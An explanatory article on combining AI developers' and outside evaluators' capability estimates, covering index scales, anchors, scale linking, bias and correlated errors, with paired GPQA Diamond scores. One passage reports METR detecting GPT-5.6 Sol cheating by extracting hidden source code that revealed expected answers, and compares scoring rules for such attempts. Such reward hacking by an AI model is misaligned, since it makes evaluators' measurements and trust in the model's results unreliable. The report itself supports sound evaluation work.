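# Combining developer and third-party estimates of AI capability when their errors are correlated

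## What is being combined, and why a plain average misleads

An AI capability estimate is a figure for how well an AI model does some kind of work, such as writing software or answering science questions. Developers publish these figures when they release a model. Research groups, government institutes and commercial testers publish their own figures for the same model, and anyone who wants a single number has to combine them. A plain average works well when the errors in the figures are unrelated, but in AI testing they are often related, because developers and outsiders run the same tests, copy scores from each other and process them with the same statistical methods.

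Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in July 2026, has both a developer estimate, from the company that built it, and an external estimate, from an outside organisation. The developer estimate appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a model.) Anthropic puts Opus 5 at 160.73 on its Anthropic ECI (AECI), with a 95% confidence interval from 157.35 to 167.11. The external estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. At the start of September 2026, Opus 5 scored 161.59 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 158.91 to 164.69.

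Epoch's index and Anthropic's AECI both turn a model's scores on many tests into one number, using a formula from educational testing. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). Epoch built its index on this method, and Anthropic added its own internal tests to Epoch's version. The plain average of the two figures is 161.16, but Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, so it is not yet clear what that average measures.

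### Who uses these figures

Forecasters use them to draw trends. Epoch AI finds that the best available models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Its trend line reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. At that rate, one point is a little less than a month of progress, and Epoch's interval for Opus 5 alone covers about five months of progress.

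Developers use capability estimates in decisions about risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, has a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. The AECI, a capability index, is part of the evidence on whether progress is speeding up. In September 2026 Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 above the long-term trend line but on roughly the same course as its models since April, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic based that conclusion more on its staff's daily experience with the model than on the index.

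The same threshold appears in the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the figure also matters to regulators. NAAIMES (2026), a network of governments that issues guidance for third-party evaluators, expects governments and businesses to need such evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI. For now, the developer makes the final decision on release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify its final safeguards, which left the public "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework".

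### What each side knows

The developer usually knows more about the model. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It can test snapshots from the middle of training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It also has tests that nobody else has. The AECI drew on hundreds of benchmarks in April, most of them internal, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

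Third parties normally test the public version of a model, which can differ from the version the developer tests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Fable 5's ranking depended on whether testers scored refusals as failures or let an older Claude model answer instead. *Behold Mythos!* found no independent evaluations of the restricted version, Mythos 5, at the time of release, so only the developer's figures were available.

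Developers also tend to know better how to run their own models. Epoch AI found that changing the harness (the software, tools and instructions through which a model takes a test) moved GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The interface used to connect to the model can matter too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. An outsider who chooses the wrong settings will usually get too low a score, and outsiders are often short of time. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. One outside test of Mythos Preview was so rushed that Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound.

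Third-party evaluators' main advantage is that they gain less from a high score. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results. To limit the effect, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and it includes these results whether they are high or low. Developers can also train a model for a particular kind of test. METR thought this was plausible for one of Mythos 5.1's strongest results, on a task where the model must speed up the training of a small language model.

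A second advantage is consistency, since Epoch applies one method to 264 models from many companies. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards, so its comparisons between companies depend on other people's test conditions.

Outside estimates vary in how independent they are. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies could submit their internal tests to third parties, who would run them and share the results while keeping the tests private. Outsiders would then have better information, but a flaw in the developer's tests would affect both estimates.

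### The terms

Most examples below come from one imaginary case in which a developer and a third party both test the same model on the GPQA Diamond benchmark.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them | GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, each with four possible answers |
| Harness | The software, tools and instructions through which a model takes a test | One harness lets the model run code and another does not |
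| Target capability | The quantity that both estimates should measure, with its tasks, settings and scoring rule | The share of difficult science questions that the model answers correctly at its highest thinking effort, without web access |
| Bias | The part of an estimate's error that does not average out over repeated measurements | The outsider's harness cuts off long answers and lowers every run by 4 points |
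| Variance | The average squared distance of an estimate from its own long-run mean | Scores that typically miss their mean by 3 points have a variance of 9 |
| Standard error | The typical size of the random part of the error: the square root of the variance | About 3 points, for a score of 77% on 198 questions |
| Covariance | The average product of two estimates' random errors | It is positive, say 6, if an easy set of questions lifts both scores |
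| Correlation (ρ) | The covariance divided by both standard errors, which gives a number from -1 to 1 | 6 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.67 |
| Weight | The multiplier given to one source; the weights sum to one | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 76% = 77.2% |

The target capability needs the most care, because people often leave it unstated. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

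The standard error in the table is realistic. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant. The difficulty of a test also affects how precisely its score measures capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to convert scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, into ECI points. A score of 50% converts to 161.6 with an error of 0.75, while 95% converts to 176 with an error of 4, because a nearly perfect score is compatible with a wide range of higher capabilities. The post warns readers not to take the exact curves seriously.

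### Why two scores can be worth little more than one

Suppose a model would answer 75% of all GPQA-style questions correctly. The benchmark's 198 questions happen to be easier for it than average, which adds 4 points to any score on that set. The developer has a slightly lucky run and reports 80%, while a third party has a slightly unlucky one and reports 78%. Their average is 79%, which is still 4 points too high. Averaging cancelled the luck in the individual runs, but it can't remove the error from the questions because both scores share it. Adding ten more testers who used the same 198 questions would still give an average near 79%.

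The outsider might instead have written fresh questions that happened to suit the model less and took 3 points off the score. With the same unlucky run, it would then have reported 71%, and the average would have been 75.5%. The fresh questions might also have been easy, but errors from separate sets of questions will often go in opposite directions, which can't happen when both estimates use the same set.

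How much this matters depends on the target capability. If the aim is only to know the model's accuracy on those 198 questions, the choice of questions introduces no error, so the correlation between the two scores' errors can be low and the second run is a useful repeat. If the aim is to know how good the model is at science questions in general, the two scores may share most of their error, so the correlation can be high.

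In the extreme case, the outsider runs no test and copies the developer's 80% into its own table. The average is still 80% and adds no information, yet a calculation that treats the two entries as independent measurements would cut the standard error by about 30%.

Copying of this kind happens in both directions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the ECI. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes scores on 32 from outside leaderboards, and takes scores on the other 14 from developers' reports. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and MMLU, so the copied scores probably matter more for older models than for Opus 5. Anthropic, in turn, took most of the roughly 300 models in its April calibration from Epoch's public dataset. A wrong score in that dataset can distort both indices. Both also rely on the assumption that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve on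 every benchmark, and can be distorted if that assumption is wrong.

If one treats the published intervals for Opus 5 as symmetrical and ignores the difference in scale, Epoch's figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points and Anthropic's about 2.5. The plain average of the two would have a standard error of about 1.5 if their errors were independent, and about 2.1 if they were perfectly correlated. When the correlation is above about 0.35, the average is less precise than Epoch's figure alone.

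If two estimates have the same standard error, the plain average is the best weighted average whatever their correlation, and only its error bar needs correcting. More generally, equal weights are best exactly when the sum of a source's variance and its covariances with the others is the same for every source (*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Developer and external estimates will seldom meet this condition because they use different amounts of data. No choice of weights removes a bias that both sources share. If both harnesses limit the model's performance, for example, any weighted average of the scores will be too low.

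### The order of the work

The standard remedy is the best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE), the unbiased weighted sum with the smallest variance. Nobody appears to have published a BLUE combination of a developer's and an outsider's capability estimates for the same model. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* is the closest work in AI, but it combines several lines of reasoning from one model and has no outside evaluator.

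Other fields offer closer precedents. *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares* (2012) applies the method to comparisons between laboratories, where the participants estimate their own systematic error. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) combines two correlated estimates of one effect, using the weight that minimises the variance. Resampling the data to account for uncertainty in that weight hardly changed the results. This is only partly reassuring for AI reports, because the study could calculate the covariance from individual records. A reader of two AI reports often has only two estimates and their intervals, and must find the correlation some other way.

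The work goes in this order:

1. Agree on the target capability and put both estimates on the same scale. If they turn out to measure different things, stop and report them side by side.
2. Correct each estimate for bias. The best evidence is a set of matched pairs, in which the developer and an outsider have each measured the same model on the same benchmark. This comes before the weights because BLUE only reduces random error, and any bias that remains will pass into the combined figure.
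3. State the standard error of each corrected estimate on the same terms. Anthropic publishes 95% intervals and Epoch 90% intervals, so their widths need converting before anyone compares them.
4. Measure the shared error. List the questions, copied scores and methods that the two estimates have in common, and put a number on the correlation, or a range if the evidence does not support a single number.
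5. Compute the weights from the standard errors and the correlation, together with the standard error of the combined estimate.
6. Test the weights. Vary the correlation within its plausible range, leave out one benchmark at a time, and see how far the answer moves. If it moves a long way, publish the range along with the central figure.

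## Making sure both estimates measure the same thing on the same scale

A developer's figure and an outsider's figure can differ because one of them is wrong or because they measure different things. Bias corrections and weights only help with errors, so the first step is to write down the target capability behind each figure. The target is defined by the model version, the effort setting (how much the model reasons before answering), the harness, the tasks and the scoring rule. If any of these differ, the gap between the figures may reflect a real difference in what they measure.

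### Gaps that are not errors

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

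| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve scores come from ARC Prize, so different incentives can't explain the gap, and more runs would not close it. The average of the two best scores is 81.3%, which is a poor estimate of Astra's performance in either harness. Effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, so adjusting for effort requires knowing which harness was used.

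ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and plans to publish both scores with clear labels. A forecaster comparing companies will normally want the Standard score. A business planning to run Astra with OpenAI's own context features will want the Provider Adapter score.

Harness labels are easy to drop when quoting scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best is 62.7%. TNW had published the mismatched comparison itself.

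OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings match real use of its products. That is a good reason to prefer them for some purposes, but it doesn't make the lower score a measurement error.

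The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

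| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If cheating counts as failure, the horizon measures what Sol achieves within the rules, which depends on both its skill and its willingness to follow them. Counting cheating as success instead measures how long a task Sol can get past the grader by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The interval under the usual rule ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it accounts for error under that rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use.

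A developer that relies on an automatic grader and never checks for cheating is in effect using the most generous rule, so its estimate would not be comparable to METR's 11.3 hours. Even if both used the same rule, their estimates might not be comparable, because METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

The best remedy is to find a pair of results with matching settings, or to ask one side to rerun the test. Both results should come from the same model version (OpenAI gave METR both the final Sol and a "railfree" version) and the same effort setting. Anthropic treats each configuration of a model as a separate model in the AECI and uses the highest-scoring one to draw its trend, so an outsider's score at a middling effort setting is not comparable with the score Anthropic uses. If no matching pair exists, the two estimates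 should appear side by side, each with its settings.

### The item response curve

Two estimates can share a target capability and still come from different tests, and a percentage on one test is not worth the same as a percentage on another. Capability indices deal with this by fitting a curve for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

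Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, whatever the slope. Real scores scatter around the curve by an amount the index estimates for each benchmark.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4.

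| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

To get from a score to a capability, turn the formula round:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score as a fraction. Suppose a developer reports 72% on ARC-AGI and an outsider reports 72% on WeirdML. The two appear to agree, but the first score implies a capability of 149.9 and the second implies 157.2. At Epoch's rate of progress, that is about six months. Scores of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, on the other hand, both imply a capability of about 150. Averaging the raw percentages would be meaningless in either case.

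The curve also allows a fairer comparison of gaps at different points on one benchmark, because the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises in proportion to capability. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4. Switching from the Standard to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's by 3.7 at maximum effort. The two comparisons used different sets of games and slightly different harnesses, so they are not an exact match. Still, the difference suggests that the gain from better context management varies, and that a correction measured on one model may fail on the next.

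### Anchors

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so it doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, and someone has to choose both. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope.

The original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set the scale by fixing one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI instead uses two models as anchors, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

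A gap of 0.84 on the old scale therefore became 20 points on the new one, or about 23.8 points per old unit. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, scored 1.97 on the old scale. That converts to 133.8, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)* lists it at 134. The two values are close even though Epoch has since changed its data and its fitting method.

The anchors have no error bars because Epoch AI defines their scores, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch could still have measured the anchors' capabilities imperfectly. If it had underestimated the gap between them by 5%, every other distance on the scale would be about 5% too large, and Opus 5, at 161.59, would be about 1.6 points too high.

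In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic anchors the AECI scale by fixing the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. One anchor alone sets the zero point but not the size of the unit, so 10 AECI points need not equal 10 ECI points. Anthropic started from Epoch's code and may have kept Epoch's second anchor, but the caption of the AECI chart doesn't mention one.

Anchors can also be set to the wrong value by mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, reports that the first AECI chart mistakenly put the October Sonnet at 130. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card. If the correction changed only the zero point, every score on the first chart was about four points too low, which is more than three months of progress at the current rate.

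A model's AECI score can shift slightly without any mistake, because Anthropic refits the whole scale whenever it adds models and tests. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July 2026 and 160.73 in September. Anthropic describes such shifts as well within its error bars, and this one is, but the drop still equals more than a month of progress. Comparisons between models should therefore use AECI scores from the same edition.

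### Linking the two scales

Epoch and Anthropic use the same curve and share an anchor, but their scores are still not directly comparable. Few tests and models connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data, as Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview card. An internal benchmark run only on Claude models does not directly measure how those models compare with GPT-5. That comparison depends on the few models and tests that appear in both datasets, so one unusual score among them can shift all the internal results up or down together.

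An outsider can't repair that connection without Anthropic's data, but can estimate how the two published scales relate by comparing models that appear on both. The usual link is a straight line:

external = a + b × internal

The intercept, a, corrects for different zero points, and the slope, b, corrects for different units. If two indices were fitted to the same scores and differed only in their anchors, a straight line would convert one to the other exactly. The AECI and the ECI use different tests, so a straight line converts between them only approximately.

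In a hypothetical example, a developer's index puts a new model at 162, with a standard error of 2.0, and an outside index puts it at 155. Both indices also cover five older models.

| Older model | Internal score | External score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 132.5 |
| B | 138 | 139 |
| C | 144 | 142 |
| D | 150 | 150 |
| E | 156 | 154 |

1. **Choose the linking models.** They should cover a wide range of capability, and both sides should have tested the same version of each. METR created a set of this kind when it revised its task suite in January: METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, which allows a comparison of the old and new horizons. Models whose scores one side copied from the other are less useful, because the two indices will agree on them almost automatically.
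2. **Leave out the model being estimated.** Here that is the new model, so only the five older ones go into the fit.
3. **Fit the line.** Ordinary least squares gives external = 13.9 + 0.9 × internal. The older models typically lie about 1.2 points from the line.
4. **Convert the internal estimate.** The new model's 162 becomes 13.9 + 0.9 × 162 = 159.7 on the external scale. Its standard error shrinks with the unit, from 2.0 to 1.8.
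5. **Add the link's own error.** Five models can't determine a line exactly, and this error has to go into the total.

The standard error of the line at a given internal score x₀ is

s × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of linking models and x̄ is their average internal score. In the example this is 1.21 × √(1/5 + 18²/360), or about 1.3 points. The converted estimate therefore has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.3²), or about 2.2. For a model in the middle of the range, the line would have added almost nothing. New models usually lie beyond the old ones, where the line is least certain.

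When the data are noisier, random error in the internal scores makes the fitted line too flat, which will usually make the converted score of a very capable model too low. A regression that allows for error in both scores reduces this problem. If the linking models scatter more widely than their standard errors can explain, the differences between the two indices on individual models are probably not just random error. The error of the converted estimate should also include that extra scatter.

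After conversion, the developer's estimate is 159.7 and the outsider's is 155, so they disagree by 4.7 points. If the analyst had included the new model in the fit, it would have pulled the line strongly towards itself, because it lies at the far end of the range. The developer's estimate would have converted to 157.2, and the disagreement would have shrunk to 2.2 points because the analyst had used it to set the conversion. The outsider's figure would also have entered the combination twice, once as an estimate and once through the line, so the errors of the two estimates would have become more closely correlated.

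Linking two scales does not make them measure the same thing. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty about the AECI is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise a model's strengths more or less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, several Claude models did better than the fit predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If Anthropic's internal tests contain more coding than Epoch's, a new Claude model that improves mainly at coding will gain more on the AECI than on the ECI. Converting its AECI score with a line fitted to older Claude models would then overstate its general capability.

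### From the AECI to METR's time horizon

The same method can link an index to a measure in different units. METR's horizon comes from a curve of the same shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty (METR, 2026). It is therefore reasonable to look for a linear relationship between an index score and the logarithm of the horizon.

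*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used public data to fit a line that predicts a model's METR time horizon from its capability score. The paper fitted the line on about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest. Its R² was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction. On today's ECI scale, the line implies that four extra points nearly double the time horizon.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* tried the same with the AECI. Anthropic had published the scores only as a chart, so the author read the values off the plot. The line for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99 and predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview.

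The R² is less impressive than it looks. It measures how well the line fits the models used to draw it, whereas the 0.85 came from models that Ho and colleagues had held back. They also warn that very high correlations are easy to get from few data points. In addition, both measures have risen steadily with each generation of models, and any two quantities that do so will be highly correlated.

A measurement of Mythos Preview would have been a much better test, but METR's tasks were too short for that. The longest takes a human about 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. When METR added the model to its tracker in May 2026, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A reading well below 40 hours could therefore reflect a bad prediction or a shortage of long tasks. METR had also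 tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's card mainly describes the final one.

The post also predicted that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five, would be 5.5 hours. This prediction is easier to check than the first because 5.5 hours is well within the range of METR's tasks.

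## Measuring and correcting bias with paired scores

When two estimates measure the same capability on the same scale, any difference between them is due to random error or bias. If the sources have biases b₁ and b₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, the combined estimate has a bias of w₁b₁ + w₂b₂. If both sources have the same bias, b, the combined estimate also has bias b, whatever the weights. If the biases differ, some weights would cancel them out, but finding those weights requires knowing the biases well enough to subtract them directly.

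BLUE assumes that someone has already subtracted each source's bias. It gives more weight to the source with less random error, which may be the more biased one. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks and its score is 5 points too high on average, with a standard error of 1.5. A third party has time for only 100 tasks, and its score is 3 points too low on average, with a standard error of 4.7. If their random errors are unrelated, BLUE gives the developer's score 91% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 4.3 points too high on average. The combined standard error is only 1.4 points, so the 95% interval would miss the true value about 85% of the time.

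### Biases in developers' figures

Developers are under strong pressure to make their models look like the best, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes published evaluations as a form of advertising. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that topping a leaderboard can bring attention and investment.

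A developer can raise a score without dishonesty by running a test in several ways and reporting the best result. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to a note in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, each score was the maximum at any effort setting. The maximum of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased. If six effort settings were equally good and luck moved each score by about 2 points, the highest of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

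Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score may be a small example. A draft of the post gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness. The live post gave 99.99%, close to ARC Prize's 99.9% at high effort. There is little reason to expect more effort to lower Astra's score, so much of the difference of about one point is probably luck.

OpenAI kept changing figures after the launch. Its FrontierMath score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured Astra, but others raised two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model checkpoint, harness and run. Anyone who collects such figures should record the date as well as the settings.

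The choice of tests can introduce a bias that you can't detect from any single score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old, and Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

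CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. A matched pair on that benchmark would therefore have shown almost no bias, even though the two sides' overall conclusions differed by six months. CAISI had committed to its test suite in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results. The suite still reflects a view of which skills matter, and part of the disagreement may be about which capability to measure.

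Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a second Chinese model, shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, a private software test on which CAISI had measured the older Opus 4.6 at 60%.

Developers can also gain from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A high score may push a model over a safety threshold, which can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release, so a developer could benefit from using a weak harness or stopping its tests early. The paired comparisons below use ordinary capability benchmarks, on which high scores are good for business. Their average gap is therefore a poor guide to the bias near a safety threshold, which may have the opposite sign.

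### Biases in outsiders' figures

Third-party evaluators' errors more often lower the score, and one cause is using the wrong settings. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2's scores on three benchmarks were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which CAISI attributes to its prompts, harness and token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write).

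In 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* named several models that outsiders could not use, so the only scores for them came from their developers. Where outsiders did have access, the cost of running many benchmarks burdened independent researchers most.

Technical failures can count as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the main set of 290 problems, with ten marked incorrect because connection errors persisted through at least ten retries each. If the model had solved those ten at the same rate as the other 280, its score would have been about 39.4%. With Grok 4, errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch didn't have time to keep retrying.

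Epoch also increased its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. It reran only some recent, strong models, so some older scores may still be too low.

An open model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found that some hosts return errors or cut answers short, and that these problems affect newly released models more than established ones. An outside estimate from launch week is therefore more likely to be too low than one from a few months later.

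Third-party evaluators often start by reproducing one of the developer's scores, as CAISI did with both Chinese models. This catches faulty set-ups, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until the scores match may also copy the developer's bias, which would make the errors in the two estimates more closely correlated.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The gap between a developer's score and a third party's can have several causes, as it did for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that it scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana quotes the livestream). Other models scored less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, on 18 April 2025 according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

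Epoch AI offers three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The public version of o3 was also a different model, according to ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release and said that every public setting used less computing power than the version it had tested.

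OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Elliot Glazer of Epoch noted that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance.

Most of the 15-point gap therefore seems to come from differences in what the two sides measured. An analyst who compared 25% directly with 10% might have subtracted 15 points from OpenAI's next score, although the correction for a like-for-like comparison was close to zero. The 10% figure was the relevant one for someone choosing a model to use, but it was too low for someone asking what o3 could do with much more computing power.

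### Eight pairs on GPQA Diamond

A fairer test of developers' accuracy compares many scores on one simple benchmark. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the developers had published their own scores. Mistral had not published one for Mistral Large, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

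| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
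| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Epoch tested each model separately by dividing the gap by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. None of the eight p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

Testing each model separately is a weak way to detect a small bias that many developers share. The gap would have to exceed 3.9 points for Grok 4, and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1, to be significant. If every developer's score were 2 points too high, a typical test in the table would detect the bias only about one time in nine.

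Pooling the gaps makes a common bias easier to see, because the random errors partly cancel and the bias remains. The eight gaps have a mean of +0.66 points and a standard deviation of 1.65, so the standard error of the mean is 1.65 / √8 = 0.58. This mean is compatible with no bias. Without Mistral, which did not produce its own score, the mean rises to +1.14 and the standard error falls to 0.38. The 95% interval for the other seven gaps is about 0.2 to 2.1 points, so developers' scores seem to be slightly higher than Epoch's.

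Eight pairs are very little evidence, though. There is a good reason to leave Mistral out, but it also has the most negative gap, and a conclusion that depends on one model is fragile. Six of the seven remaining gaps are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight.

The pairs also share one set of questions and one outside evaluator. If Epoch's set-up cost every model a single point, that would explain almost the whole gap, and the developers' scores could be accurate. Epoch acknowledges that its test would not capture a systematic bias in its own method. (The gaps also vary less than Epoch's standard errors would suggest, which is a sign of shared error.)

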